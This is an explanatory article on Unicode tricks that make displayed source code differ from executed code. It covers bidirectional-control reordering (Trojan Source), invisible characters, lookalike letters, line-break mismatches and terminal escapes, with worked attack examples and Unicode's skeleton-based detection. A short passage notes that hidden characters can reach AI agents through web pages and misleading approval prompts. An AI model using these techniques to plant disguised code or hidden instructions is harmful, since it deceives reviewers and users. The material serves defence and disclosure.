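# Invisible and deceptive characters that make displayed code differ from executed code

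## How the same stored text reaches a reader and a machine

Deceptive characters in source code make the text on a screen differ from the text a computer acts on. Some are invisible, some look like other characters, and some change the order in which nearby characters appear. A person reviewing a program sees shapes drawn by a renderer, the software that displays text, while a compiler or command shell works from the stored characters.

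The Unicode Consortium maintains the text standard that nearly all modern software uses. Its *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), edited by Robin Leroy and Mark Davis, describes the basic problem as two lines of code that differ in memory but look the same, or confusingly similar, on the screen. A contributor can use such a pair to pass off malicious code as harmless. The problem can also arise by accident. A programmer who switches keyboard layouts partway through a Russian name can leave a Latin O in it, then get an unknown-name error even though every letter looks right.

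### From bytes to code points

A file holds bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode turns them into text in two layers. The upper layer gives every character a number called a code point, written in hexadecimal after "U+". For example, the small Latin letter a is U+0061. Code points run from U+0000 to U+10FFFF, for a total of 1,114,112.

The lower layer is an encoding, a rule for writing code points as bytes, and the most common one is UTF-8. According to *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard, UTF-8 uses one byte for each character of ASCII, the old 128-character set that covers English letters, digits and basic punctuation. Letters of many other alphabets take two bytes, everything from U+0800 to U+FFFF takes three, and higher code points take four. ASCII byte values never occur inside the encoding of a non-ASCII character, so a program that searches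 for a quotation mark cannot mistake part of a Thai letter for one. A lot of older software therefore handles UTF-8 without trouble, and passes along characters that its programmers never considered.

### Two paths from the same code points

To display text, a renderer decodes the bytes into code points, looks up each character, resolves the control characters and draws glyphs. A glyph is the shape that a font draws for one or more code points. Code points and glyphs often don't match one to one. A font may draw "f" and "i" as a single joined shape, and an x with a dot below it is stored as an x followed by a separate code point for the dot.

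The renderer also determines the order in which characters appear. Text is stored in logical order, roughly the order in which someone would type it, and the renderer converts this to display order using the Bidirectional Algorithm, which Unicode prescribes. In an English sentence containing a Hebrew word, for example, the first Hebrew letter in memory appears at the right end of the word. Unicode has much looser requirements for appearance in general. Plain text must be legible, but the Unicode Consortium does not expect two renderers to make the same text look alike.

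A compiler decodes the same bytes, splits the text into tokens, such as keywords, names, operators and quoted strings, and then works out how the tokens fit together. A shell splits a line into words and usually takes the first as the command to run. Both read the characters in logical order and neither uses a font. Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source*, a study of source code that displays in a misleading order, notes that compilers typically do not process formatting characters before parsing.

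How a machine interprets an invisible character therefore depends on the programming language. The *ECMAScript® 2024 Language Specification* (2024), which defines JavaScript, allows two invisible joining characters, U+200C and U+200D, in a name after its first character, but treats U+FEFF, another zero-width character, as white space. Adding a joiner to a JavaScript variable name makes it refer to a different variable. Boucher and Anderson were surprised to find that in C#, a name containing an invisible direction control still referred to the same variable as the name without it.

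### Control, format and default-ignorable characters

Unicode sorts code points into seven basic types. One type, graphic characters, includes letters, digits, punctuation, symbols and spaces. Most problems with invisible characters come from two other types, control characters and format characters, which differ in their history and in how they are handled on screen.

Unicode has 65 control characters, U+0000 to U+001F and U+007F to U+009F, which date from the age of teleprinters. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* assigns meanings to ten of them, including tab and line feed, and generally leaves the meaning of the others to the application processing the text. One of these others is ESC, U+001B, which introduces an escape sequence. In the sequence ESC A, the second code point is U+0041, the ordinary letter A. A text editor may display it as that letter, while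 a terminal that supports the sequence interprets it as part of a command.

Format characters have no visible form of their own in most cases, but they affect the text around them, and several writing systems depend on them:

- Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese do not put visible spaces between words. The zero-width space, U+200B, marks where a word or line may break.
- Persian sometimes needs a letter in a different joining shape from the one a font would choose, which the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, can request. Indic scripts use it and the zero-width joiner, U+200D, to choose between forms of a consonant.
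- Hebrew, Arabic and Syriac need bidirectional controls, which change the direction in which nearby text is displayed, where the automatic ordering would leave a mixed line hard to read.

Variation selectors have a similar function, though Unicode classes them as combining marks. Each specifies a particular form of the character before it, such as a regional shape of a Chinese character or the emoji version of "#".

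Almost all format characters and all variation selectors are also default-ignorable, which means that a renderer that does not support them should draw nothing. The Unicode Consortium's *Implementation Guidelines* give the example of a joiner, which is invisible even when supported. For an unsupported Devanagari letter, the renderer should draw a box, because a blank would suggest that the text has nothing there. The rule also covers some unassigned code points, including all those between U+E0000 and U+E0FFF, so that old software will draw nothing for format characters added later.

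The same guidelines exclude control characters and private-use characters, whose meaning depends on private agreement. If a renderer can neither interpret nor display one of these, it should show a visible substitute "to avoid security problems". The guidelines are not binding, and they also permit a "Show Hidden" mode that displays invisible characters as glyphs on request. Unicode 18.0, released in September 2026, went a little further by recommending that improper uses of variation selectors be made visible, because researchers had shown that invisible sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications.

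### A worked example

Take the string "user", and then the same string with a zero-width space at the end.

| | "user" | "user" and U+200B |
|---|---|---|
| On screen | user | user |
| Code points | U+0075 U+0073 U+0065 U+0072 | U+0075 U+0073 U+0065 U+0072 U+200B |
| Number of code points | 4 | 5 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 75 73 65 72 | 75 73 65 72 E2 80 8B |
| Number of bytes | 4 | 7 |

The three extra bytes come from UTF-8's rule for code points between U+0800 and U+FFFF. In binary, 200B is 0010 000000 001011, split into groups of four, six and six bits. UTF-8 puts 1110 in front of the first group and 10 in front of each of the others, which gives 11100010 10000000 10001011, or E2 80 8B.

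A comparison in JavaScript looks like this, with the hidden character written as a visible escape, printable notation that stands in for a character nobody could otherwise see:

```
"user".length                // 4
"user\u{200B}".length        // 5
"user" === "user\u{200B}"    // false
```

If the raw character replaced the escape, the last line would appear to compare a string with itself and return false. Boucher and Anderson mention this as a simple way to make a comparison fail without changing how the code looks. If a program shows an administrator's menu to everyone whose role is not "user", adding one zero-width space inside the quotation marks shows it to ordinary users as well. Trimming the string will usually not help because the zero-width space, despite its name, is a format character that Unicode does not list as white space.

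### What changes between the screen and the machine

The zero-width space deceives readers because it is in the text but invisible. Other deceptions rely on different mismatches, such as a changed character order or a substituted letter.

| What differs | What a person sees | What the machine has |
|---|---|---|
| Order | abcfed | abc, then the bidirectional control U+202E, then def |
| Identity | port | p, Cyrillic o (U+043E), r, t |
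| Presence | user | user and a zero-width space |
| Equivalence after conversion | file | the single character U+FB01 (a joined "fi"), then le, which a later step converts to plain "file" |
| Terminal state | a clean screen, or a line that another has overwritten | the whole text, including the escape sequence that wiped or replaced part of it |

A defense against one of these can miss the others. A scanner for bidirectional controls won't flag a Cyrillic o. Normalization converts equivalent character sequences to one standard sequence. Some of its standard forms split the joined "fi" into two letters, but none replaces the Cyrillic o or removes the zero-width space.

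Unicode could not have avoided the identity problem by giving lookalikes a single code point. Latin, Cyrillic and Greek each have an o that looks the same in most fonts, but the Unicode Consortium kept the three separate because they belong to different scripts and many older encodings already distinguished them. Merging lookalike capitals would have broken conversion to lowercase. Latin B and Greek Beta look alike, but their lowercase forms are b and β, so a program could not have determined which one to produce. The Consortium also states that no character encoding is free of spoofing.

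Line breaks can also differ between an editor and a compiler. Leroy and Davis give the example of a C comment that ends with U+2028, a line separator that C does not recognize as the end of a line. An editor that does recognize it shows a safety check on the line below the comment, but the compiler treats the check as part of the comment. Syntax coloring is unlikely to reveal this, since the editor colors the text according to its own line breaks.

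Unlike the rest, characters that change a terminal's state can affect text far from where they appear. According to MITRE's *CWE-150*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, escape sequences can move the cursor, clear the screen and draw fake prompts, and on some terminals they can run code. The technique dates back to at least 1994.

### Who can insert the characters

Boucher and Anderson assume an attacker who can propose a change to a program, change one of its dependencies, or post sample code where programmers will copy it. None of these routes requires control of the victim's compiler, and people check the code differently in each case.

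When someone submits a change to an open-source project, a maintainer reviews it by reading the changed lines. Boucher and Anderson regard such review as the main safeguard against planted flaws. Packages, which are ready-made components that other programs install, get less scrutiny. Their source is checked only if someone reads it before adding or updating the package.

Readers check a command or a few lines of code from a web page by looking them over before pasting. Bidirectional controls survive copying and pasting in most browsers, editors and operating systems, so the pasted text can be as misleading as the original. A page can also put something on the clipboard other than what the reader selected.

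Text can now also reach a machine that acts on it without anyone pasting it. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as shell commands, reads documentation, web pages and bug reports written by strangers. A person who skims the same page may see none of its hidden characters. Many agent tools show an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses an action before it runs, but the prompt is also displayed text. MITRE lists a case in which an application asked permission to use a file and removed the escape sequences from the name it displayed but not from the name it then used, so the user could grant access to the wrong file.

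### Two precedents

Both of the best-known early cases targeted ordinary computer users. In July 2000 someone registered the domain paypai.com and sent emails telling PayPal customers that a large sum of money was waiting for them. Techdirt's *Fake PayPal* reported at the time that the link spelled the name with a capital I at the end, as paypaI.com, which in many fonts looks identical to the real name with a small l. Domain names ignore capitalization, so the browser went to paypai.com, where the site collected passwords. Every character was plain ASCII. Sollitto (2001), writing from PayPal the following January, called the site "infamous" and perhaps the best known of several such imitations.

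The second case changed the display order with the right-to-left override, U+202E, a bidirectional control that makes the text after it run from right to left. A post on the security mailing list Bugtraq gives a harmless example, shown in the first row of the table above, in which "def" appears as "fed". The control can also move the ending of a file name, so that a text file stored as "photo", U+202E, "gpj.txt" appears as "phototxt.jpg" and a person takes it for a picture.

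In 2011 criminals were using this to email programs disguised as documents. Krebs on Security's *‘Right-to-Left Override’ Aids Email Attacks* (2011) reported that a Mac displayed a Windows program, cmd.exe, as "evilexe.doc". Sean (2011), in *edocinU edirrevO tfeL ot thgiR gnisU erawlaM*, a post with a reversed title on the security company F-Secure's blog, examined a sample that arrived in a zip archive. Windows showed the file as an application ending in .exe while it was in the archive, but once extracted it appeared to end in .doc.

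## How bidirectional controls reorder source code

The disguised file names of 2011 needed one invisible character and only had to fool someone briefly. Deceptive source code is harder to make, because the stored text has to be a valid program and the displayed text has to look like a different valid program. Boucher and Anderson showed in 2021 that an attacker can do both in most widely used languages, using control characters that Unicode provides for Hebrew and Arabic text.

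### The Bidirectional Algorithm

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but numbers and English names inside them run from left to right, so a renderer needs rules for ordering mixed text. The annex to the Unicode standard that defines the Bidirectional Algorithm sets out these rules (Goregaokar and Leroy, 2025). The edition for Unicode 18.0 has the same controls and system of levels (Goregaokar and Leroy, 2026).

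The algorithm starts from a direction class, which Unicode assigns to every character:

- Strong characters have a fixed direction. Latin and Cyrillic letters run left to right, and Hebrew and Arabic letters run right to left.
- Weak characters are mainly digits and the signs that go with them. The digits of a number keep their usual order, but nearby letters affect where the number appears.
- Neutral characters include spaces and most punctuation. If the text on both sides runs the same way, they follow it. Otherwise they follow the direction of the passage they are in.

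Much of a program's structure consists of weak and neutral characters, such as quotation marks, brackets and operators, so a single right-to-left letter can move a lot of code on screen.

The algorithm next gives each character a level, a number that is even for left-to-right text and odd for right-to-left text. In an English paragraph, the English is at level 0, a Hebrew word is at level 1, and a number just after the Hebrew word is at level 2. The renderer takes the highest level on the line and reverses every unbroken run of characters at that level or above. It then repeats this for each lower level, down to the lowest odd one.

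The annex includes an example in which a Hebrew variable name makes a comparison misleading. Here it is with capitals standing for right-to-left letters:

```
Stored:     x + TAV == 1
Levels:     000011111112
Displayed:  x + 1 == VAT
```

The equals signs and the spaces around them sit between a right-to-left name and a number. Numbers count as right-to-left text for this purpose, so the equals signs and spaces get level 1, like the name. When the renderer reverses everything from level 1 up, the number moves to the left of the name. A reader sees x + 1 compared with TAV, while the compiler compares x + TAV with 1.

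### The nine controls

Boucher and Anderson list nine bidirectional controls that are useful for reordering attacks:

| Abbreviation | Code point | Name | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRE | U+202A | Left-to-right embedding | Starts a left-to-right passage |
| RLE | U+202B | Right-to-left embedding | Starts a right-to-left passage |
| LRO | U+202D | Left-to-right override | Makes the characters after it behave like left-to-right letters |
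| RLO | U+202E | Right-to-left override | Makes the characters after it behave like right-to-left letters |
| LRI | U+2066 | Left-to-right isolate | Starts a left-to-right passage that cannot reorder the text outside it |
| RLI | U+2067 | Right-to-left isolate | Does the same for a right-to-left passage |
| FSI | U+2068 | First strong isolate | Starts an isolate that takes its direction from its first strong character |
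| PDF | U+202C | Pop directional formatting | Ends the latest embedding or override |
| PDI | U+2069 | Pop directional isolate | Ends the latest isolate, along with any embedding or override still open inside it |

Letters keep their own direction inside an embedding, so an English word in a right-to-left embedding still reads normally, although it may change places with its neighbors. An override changes the direction of the letters themselves, so a right-to-left override displays an English word backward. Overrides have legitimate uses, such as displaying part numbers that mix Hebrew letters, Latin letters and digits, but Goregaokar and Leroy advise avoiding them wherever possible for security reasons.

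Isolates are newer. Unicode added them in version 6.3 because embeddings disturbed the text around them too much. Suppose that an English line contains a Hebrew title followed by a page count, and that a pair of controls surrounds the title:

```
Stored:           see TITLE - 25 pages
With RLE and PDF: see 25 - ELTIT pages
With RLI and PDI: see ELTIT - 25 pages
```

The embedding affects the text after it much as a Hebrew letter would, so the number is reordered along with the title. The isolate acts like a neutral character, so the number stays where the writer put it.

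All of these controls stop working at the end of the paragraph. *PEP 672*, a guide to Unicode risks in Python (Viktorin, 2021), notes that most code editors and terminals treat each line as a new paragraph. An attacker therefore has to reorder each line separately, but a control left open does not scramble the rest of the file, which would give the attack away.

### Two small examples

Boucher and Anderson first give the sequence RLI, a, b, c, PDI, which they show displaying as "c b a". Under the algorithm's rules, real Latin letters in this sequence display as "a b c". The base level inside the isolate is 1, and left-to-right letters go up to level 2, so the renderer reverses them once at level 2 and again at level 1. An RLO does produce "c b a", because it makes the letters count as right-to-left, so they stay at level 1 and are reversed only once.

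Their second example, which puts two isolates inside a third, works as they describe. The stored sequence is RLI, then "abc" between LRI and PDI, then "def" between LRI and PDI, then a final PDI. With a space added between the two groups, the steps are:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Stored | abc def |
| Levels | 2221222 |
| After reversing level 2 | cba fed |
| After reversing levels 1 and 2 | def abc |

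The first reversal reverses the characters in each group. The second reverses the whole line, which restores the spelling but swaps the groups. With more layers of reversal, an attacker can move blocks of any size into almost any order, and every word in them still reads correctly. Boucher and Anderson describe the result as an anagram of one program that looks like another.

### Getting past the parser

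A bidirectional control placed at random in a program usually causes a syntax error, but most languages allow one in a comment or a string literal. Compilers ignore the contents of comments, and string literals (quoted text that the program uses as data) can often contain any character.

The parser ends a comment or string at its closing marker, but the renderer treats that marker as ordinary punctuation and applies any open bidirectional control until the end of the line. A control inside a comment can therefore change where the closing marker and the code after it appear on screen.

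Python allows bidirectional controls only in strings and comments. Comments run to the end of the line, so there is no code after them to rearrange. Viktorin says these rules limit the danger but do not remove it, because a string can end in the middle of a line.

### Three ways to change a program

The first technique, the early return, makes a function stop before it has done its work. Python programmers often begin a function with a docstring, a string that explains what the function is for. Boucher and Anderson use one to hide a return statement in a function that subtracts money from a bank balance. A simplified version of the line, without the control, looks like this:

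```
Displayed:  """Take the amount from the account, then return; """
Stored:     """Take the amount from the account, then """ ;return
```

The balance starts at 100, and the program calls the function to subtract 50. According to the displayed code, the balance should then be 50. It stays at 100 because Python executes the return and never reaches the subtraction.

Early returns are harder to disguise in C and languages with similar comments. The marker that closes a C comment, `*/`, looks wrong when reversed to `/*`. An attacker can write `/*/`, which reads the same in both directions, but this is unusual enough to attract attention, and a semicolon remains visible at the end of the line.

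Commenting-out does the opposite: a piece of apparent code is really part of a comment. The project's website, Trojan Source's *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, has a C program that sets the variable `isAdmin` to false and then seems to check it before printing "You are an admin." Without the controls, the important line is:

```
Displayed:  /* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
Stored:     /* if (isAdmin) { begin admins only */
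```

The program prints the message for everyone because the compiler skips the check along with the rest of the comment. The brace that appears to close the check must also be in a comment, or the program would not compile.

Mirroring makes it easier to disguise reordered code. In right-to-left text, the renderer swaps the shapes of paired characters so that an opening bracket still looks like one, and a stored `}` appears as `{`. It also swaps `<` and `>`, so a comparison can appear to point the other way.

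The third technique is the stretched string, in which a string contains text that appears to come after it. In outline, the JavaScript example compares a user's access level with "user":

```
Displayed:  if (level != "user") { // check for admin
Stored:     if (level != "user // check for admin") {
```

The user's level is "user", so the displayed program should print nothing. The stored program compares that level with a longer string, so the two differ and it prints the admin message. The same method works on JavaScript's regular expressions, which are search patterns with their own opening and closing marks, and on variable names in a few languages, such as Ruby, that allow bidirectional controls in them.

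After publication, open-source contributors found a version of the commenting-out attack that needs no reordering. An invisible character in the middle of a comment's closing marker prevents the compiler from recognizing the marker. The comment looks closed, but the compiler treats the code on the lines below as part of it.

Attackers have long tried to hide harmful changes in very small edits. In 2003 someone tried to add a back door to the Linux kernel by writing `=` where a comparison needed `==`. The back door would have given an ordinary user full control of the machine. Experienced developers spotted it because the missing character was visible on close reading. When bidirectional controls reorder the displayed code, a reviewer can read just as closely and still see a correct program.

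### Tests of languages, editors and code hosts

The tests date from 2021 to 2023, and many of the products have changed since. In November 2021, Boucher and Anderson announced results for C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The version they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023 added SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. In each language they wrote programs that appeared to print nothing but printed "You are an admin."

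All three techniques worked in all 12 languages, though some of the displayed code looked odd:

| Technique | Displayed code looked normal | Displayed code was valid but unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Early return | Python, SQL, assembly, Solidity | C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Bash |
| Commenting-out | All 12 | None |
| Stretched string | All except assembly and Solidity | Assembly, Solidity |

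Commenting-out was the most convincing technique across languages. In Rust it triggered a warning about an unused variable, but an attacker could easily avoid this. The Bash result comes from zsh, a different shell that runs many of the same scripts. Boucher and Anderson got the same results with a Chinese and an Israeli text encoding as with UTF-8.

Only Solidity's compiler already had a defense. It rejected source code containing the older controls, embeddings and overrides, but accepted isolates, which were enough for the attack.

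In October 2021, Boucher and Anderson also looked at how ten editors and three code hosts displayed the deceptive programs on Windows 10, macOS Big Sur and Ubuntu 20.04. In the table, "misleading" means the program looked the way an attacker would want, and a dash means they had no result for that combination.

| Product | Windows | macOS | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code, Atom | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading |
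| Sublime Text | Controls had no effect | Controls had no effect | Controls had no effect |
| IntelliJ | Controls visible | Controls visible | Controls visible |
| Notepad++ | Controls visible | – | – |
| Eclipse | Garbled | Misleading | Misleading |
| Visual Studio | Garbled | Misleading | – |
| Xcode | – | Misleading | – |
| Vim | Garbled | Code points visible | Code points visible |
| Emacs | Misleading | Underscores | Misleading |
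| GitHub, Bitbucket, GitLab | Misleading in Chrome, Firefox and Edge | Misleading in the same three browsers, wrong order in Safari | Misleading in Chrome and Firefox |

The results for code hosts matter most for open-source projects, where maintainers often review changes in a browser. Differences between systems could also help reviewers, because a change that looks fine in Eclipse on a Mac may look garbled to a colleague using Eclipse on Windows.

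Strange coloring could reveal some attacks in some editors, because editors usually show comments in a different color from code. The cursor also tends to jump when someone moves through a reordered line with the arrow keys. Boucher and Anderson doubted that most developers would notice either sign in a large review, and pointed out that an attacker could test the attack in the target's own tools beforehand.

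### Disclosure

Boucher and Anderson sent their first private reports on July 25, 2021, and waited 99 days before publishing so that suppliers could fix their products. All 19 organizations they contacted confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to releasing a patch. Eleven had programs that pay for reports of security flaws, and five of those paid an average of $2,246.

Some recipients closed the report immediately because it did not look like a familiar type of flaw. Reports that named a specific product at risk worked best. Teams also disagreed about who should fix the problem. The Java team considered it a matter for code editors, while the Rust and GCC teams added checks to their compilers.

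On October 18, 2021, MITRE issued two CVEs, entries in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities. CVE-2021-42574 covers bidirectional reordering, and CVE-2021-42694 covers lookalike letters, which can make the names of two different functions look identical. MITRE listed both as problems with the Unicode specification rather than with any particular compiler.

In 2017, someone raised a technique similar to stretched strings in the Go project's public issue tracker, but the discussion did not lead to a patch. The Unicode Consortium responded to the 2021 disclosure by assembling a group of specialists in text processing, programming languages and development tools early in 2022, according to *Source Code Handling* (Davis, 2023). The group's work led to *Unicode Source Code Handling*, which covers several kinds of misleading order that can occur without any of the nine controls.

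### Reordering without overrides

Unicode has three more bidirectional controls, called marks: the left-to-right mark (U+200E), the right-to-left mark (U+200F), and the Arabic letter mark (U+061C). Each is invisible but affects the surrounding text exactly as a letter of its direction would. A mark does not open a passage, so it needs no closing character.

The Unicode Consortium gives an example in Rust, with right-to-left marks around an operator:

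```
Displayed:  return x >> 8;
Stored:     return x << 8;
```

With right-to-left marks on both sides, the operator becomes right-to-left, and the renderer mirrors its two signs, so `<<` appears as `>>`. The reader sees a right shift by eight places, which divides x by 256, but the program runs a left shift, which multiplies x by 256. If x is 256, the function returns 65,536 instead of 1. The marks are outside any string or comment, and Rust has accepted them there since version 1.9.

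A C++ example puts one right-to-left mark in each of two strings. The program chooses between the strings according to whether the number of errors is zero:

```
Displayed:  errors == 0 ? " 0 " : ""
Stored:     errors == 0 ? "" : " 0 "
```

The program reports "encountered 0 errors" when there are some, but it appears to do so when there are none, because the renderer reverses everything between the two marks, including the quotation marks and the colon. Boucher and Anderson proposed requiring programmers to close every control within its string or comment, which they said would make it impossible to distort code outside. The marks in this example are inside strings and need no closing, yet they still rearrange the code between them.

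Ordinary letters can have the same effect. Viktorin gives a line of Python, shown here with A standing for the Hebrew letter alef:

```
Displayed:  s = "A"    # 100 * "A" is assigned
Stored:     s = "A" * 100 #    "A" is assigned
```

The displayed line seems to store one letter, followed by an explanatory comment, but Python stores 100 copies of the letter. Viktorin gets a similar display by placing a right-to-left mark beside a Latin x. The string then has 200 characters, half of them invisible, and the apparent comment contains only ASCII.

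The Unicode Consortium gives an example of an Ada loop that seems to go through the Hebrew alphabet from its first letter, alef, to its last, tav. In the stored text, tav comes first. Both letters are right-to-left and the punctuation between them is neutral, so the renderer reverses the range and puts alef on the left. Ada treats a range that starts after its end as empty, so the loop never runs. A programmer could easily write this by accident, since the line looks right.

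Different variable names can also look identical. Davis gives the example of two names stored as A, alef, 1 and A, 1, alef. In the first name, the digit follows the alef, so the renderer puts it to the alef's left, and both names look like A, 1, alef.

More often, reordering just makes code hard to read. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a line of C# prints an error message, and someone translates the message and a variable name into Hebrew. The program still works, but the renderer splits the message in two and shows the values after it in the wrong order.

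Banning the nine controls would catch none of these examples. Banning right-to-left letters would catch those that depend on letters, but would also stop people from writing messages and comments in Hebrew or Arabic. The Unicode Consortium therefore does not recommend forbidding the characters, but recommends that editors order each line by its lexical structure, so that a name or string cannot reorder the code around it.

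### Line breaks

A comment can also mislead without any change in character order if the editor and the compiler treat different characters as line endings. In the C example described earlier, the line separator U+2028 sits between the comment and a safety check. The editor displays the check on a new line, but the compiler reads it as part of the comment and ignores it. The check should have stopped a function from continuing with a null pointer, which points to nothing.

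In Ada 2005, text that looks like part of a comment can also run as code. The language treats U+0085, an old control character meaning "next line", as the end of a line, but some editors do not. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a comment warning that the program must not return yet because it still has to close a file. A U+0085 just before the word "return" turns the rest of that line into code, so the program returns without closing the file. Even if the editor shows a visible symbol for the U+0085, a reviewer may not realize that it means a new line.

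Python has a similar problem with the carriage return, U+000D, a control character that some older systems used alone to end a line. Python still accepts it as a line ending, but Viktorin notes that some editors display it as an unknown character or as nothing. In those editors, a function call placed after a comment and a carriage return looks like the end of the comment, but Python runs it.

Goregaokar and Leroy class the line separator (U+2028) as white space rather than as the end of a paragraph. A bidirectional control left open before it therefore continues to affect the text on the next displayed line, although an ordinary line break would usually have stopped it.

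A search for bidirectional controls does not find these line-break tricks. The Unicode Consortium recommends that programming languages and editors recognize the same set of line breaks, so that a comment ends in the same place for the reader and the compiler.

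## Lookalike letters in identifiers and how they are detected

A lookalike letter changes what a name refers to without affecting the layout, whereas reordered text and unusual line breaks make code appear in the wrong place. The names of variables, functions and classes are called identifiers, and many languages, including Java, Go, Rust and Swift, allow non-English letters in them.

### Two misleading programs

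Boucher and Anderson wrote a C++ program with two functions that both seem to be called sayHello. One has a Latin H. The other has a Cyrillic letter of the same shape, U+041D, shown here as a visible escape:

```
sayHello
say\u{041D}ello
```

A reader expects the program to print a greeting, but it calls the function with the Cyrillic letter in its name and prints "Goodbye, World!" An attacker could do more damage by adding a lookalike of a common function to a shared library. Boucher and Anderson give the example of a fake hashPassword that leaks the password over the network, then returns the same value as the real function.

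They had already tried putting invisible characters in function names, and most compilers rejected them. The Cyrillic letter worked in ten of their twelve languages, all except assembly and Solidity. Only three compilers flagged it. Rust's compiler issued a warning but still built the program. GNU's C and C++ compilers, gcc and g++, stopped with errors about a stray token, but this was not really a defense against lookalikes, because the version they tested, version 7, would also have rejected a legitimate Russian name. Hyatt (2020) records in *Document support for extended identifiers added to GCC 10 in changes.html* that GCC began accepting such letters typed directly into names in version 10.

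Editors gave even less protection against lookalike letters than against reordered text. The reordering attack had failed in Sublime Text, IntelliJ and Notepad++, but these editors displayed the fake sayHello convincingly. Only Eclipse and Vim on Windows failed to draw the lookalike letter properly.

The second program comes from the Unicode Consortium. It is a C function that seems to fill a matrix with zeros. In simplified form, with U+0456, a Cyrillic letter that looks like i, written as an escape:

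```
for (int i = 0; i < height; ++i) {
  double* line = grid[i];
  for (int \u{0456} = 0; \u{0456} < width; ++\u{0456})
    line[i] = 0.0;
}
```

On screen, both loops use a variable called i. C allows this, and the inner i would hide the outer one, so the last line would clear every cell of the row. In the stored program, the inner loop counts with a Cyrillic i, but the last line uses the Latin i, which does not change during the inner loop. For a three-by-three matrix, the program clears the three cells on the diagonal three times each and leaves the other six unchanged. If the matrix has more rows than columns, the program also writes past the end of some rows.

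A keyboard mix-up can put lookalike letters in an identifier even in a project that uses only Latin names. For example, a programmer who starts typing `XMLDocument` just after writing a comment in Russian may get a Cyrillic X and M.

### How a skeleton is computed

A computer can easily distinguish lookalike letters, but it is harder to determine which characters a person would confuse. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), version 18.0.0, provides a table that maps characters to prototypes, which are one or more characters that stand for a shape. The prototype of Cyrillic а is Latin a, and the prototype of œ is o followed by e. A character with no entry in the table is its own prototype.

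The basic form of the skeleton takes four steps:

1. Decompose the string, so that an accented letter becomes a plain letter followed by a separate accent.
2. Remove all default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Decompose the result again.

Here is the calculation for "paypal" with a Cyrillic а in both places:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored text | p, U+0430, y, p, U+0430, l |
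| Decompose | No change |
| Remove default-ignorable characters | No change |
| Replace with prototypes | p, a, y, p, a, l |
| Decompose again | paypal |

The genuine name has the same skeleton, so the two strings are confusable. The spelling with a capital I used in the 2000 fraud also has the skeleton "paypal", because the prototype of capital I is lowercase l.

The first step, decomposition, separates the marks in Ě and Ĕ from the letter E, so the table can match the two characters by treating the pointed and rounded marks as alike. The second step removes default-ignorable characters, so "user" with a trailing zero-width space gets the same skeleton as plain "user".

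A skeleton is useful only for comparison. It can mix scripts and may not even be a valid identifier, so programs should not display it or use it in place of the original name. It can also change between Unicode versions, so a database that stores skeletons has to recompute them after an update.

The Unicode Consortium built the table by searching many fonts for characters with identical shapes and adding lists from volunteers, including native speakers of various languages. It removed pairs that were always distinct at common sizes. The table is necessarily approximate. If one character resembles a second, and the second resembles a third, the table treats all three as confusable, which is quick to compute but sometimes too broad. For example, the table treats i and the Turkish dotless ı as the same because they look identical under an acute accent.

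The table can also miss lookalike pairs. On some common platforms, two spellings of the Tamil word *shri* look identical although they begin with different letters. Those letters normally look quite different, and the table cannot record that they match only in this word.

### Adding display order

The four steps compare characters in the order in which they are stored, so they miss names like the earlier pair with an alef and a digit, which look identical only because of reordering. Davis, Leroy and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing*, the proposal that led to Unicode's working group on source code, gave a name that appears as a, 2, 1, alef whether the alef is stored last, second to last or just after the a. The Unicode Consortium's answer is a function called bidiSkeleton, which puts the characters in display order before it applies the four steps. It also moves combining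 marks back behind their letters and replaces each mirrored character with the one whose shape appears on screen. The standard's own example compares two strings, shown here without their Hebrew vowel points:

| Step | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Latin A, 1, <, shin | Greek Alpha, shin, >, 1 |
| Display order | Latin A, 1, <, shin | Greek Alpha, 1, >, shin |
| Mirrored | Latin A, 1, <, shin | Greek Alpha, 1, <, shin |
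| Basic skeleton | A, l, <, shin | A, l, <, shin |

The reordering has to come first because replacing a character with its prototype can change its direction class.

Two strings can look the same on a left-to-right line but different on a right-to-left line, so bidiSkeleton takes the direction as an input. The term "skeleton" now means the left-to-right version. This version takes longer to compute than the basic form, but a program can skip the reordering for any name without right-to-left characters, because the left-to-right result is the same without it.

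### Why checking for mixed scripts is not enough

A skeleton comparison needs two strings. Unicode also has a test for mixed scripts, which needs only one. The false "paypal" might be suspicious even on its own, because it mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters.

Each character has a set of scripts, and digits and other shared characters count as belonging to every script. A string's resolved script set contains the scripts that all its characters share. If that set is empty, the string is mixed-script; otherwise, it is single-script. Ordinary Japanese text mixes several scripts, so Unicode adds combined writing systems such as "Japanese" to the sets of the relevant characters. The table below omits one of these, a combination of Han and Latin, which appears in every set that contains Latin.

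| String | Resolved script set | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, all Latin | Latin | Single-script |
| Circle, all Cyrillic | Cyrillic | Single-script |
| Circle, with Cyrillic C, c and e | Empty | Mixed-script |
| Circ1e, with the digit 1 | Latin | Single-script |
| ねガ, from two Japanese scripts | Japanese | Single-script |

Unicode uses these sets to classify confusable pairs:

- Single-script confusables have at least one script in common. The Croatian word *ljeto* can begin with the letters l and j or with a single character that looks like both, and each spelling is Latin.
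- Mixed-script confusables have no script in common. The genuine "paypal" and the one with Cyrillic letters are an example.
- Whole-script confusables are mixed-script confusables in which each string is single-script. An example is "scope" in Latin and the same shapes entirely in Cyrillic.

The all-Cyrillic "scope" passes a mixed-script test because all its letters belong to one script. A tool could check whether a name has a lookalike in another script, but Latin and Cyrillic share so many shapes that this would flag many ordinary words. The Unicode Consortium suggests using context. In a web address, "circle" is unremarkable in Latin letters before .com and in Cyrillic letters before the Russian ending .рф, but a browser might warn about Cyrillic letters before .com or Latin letters before .рф.

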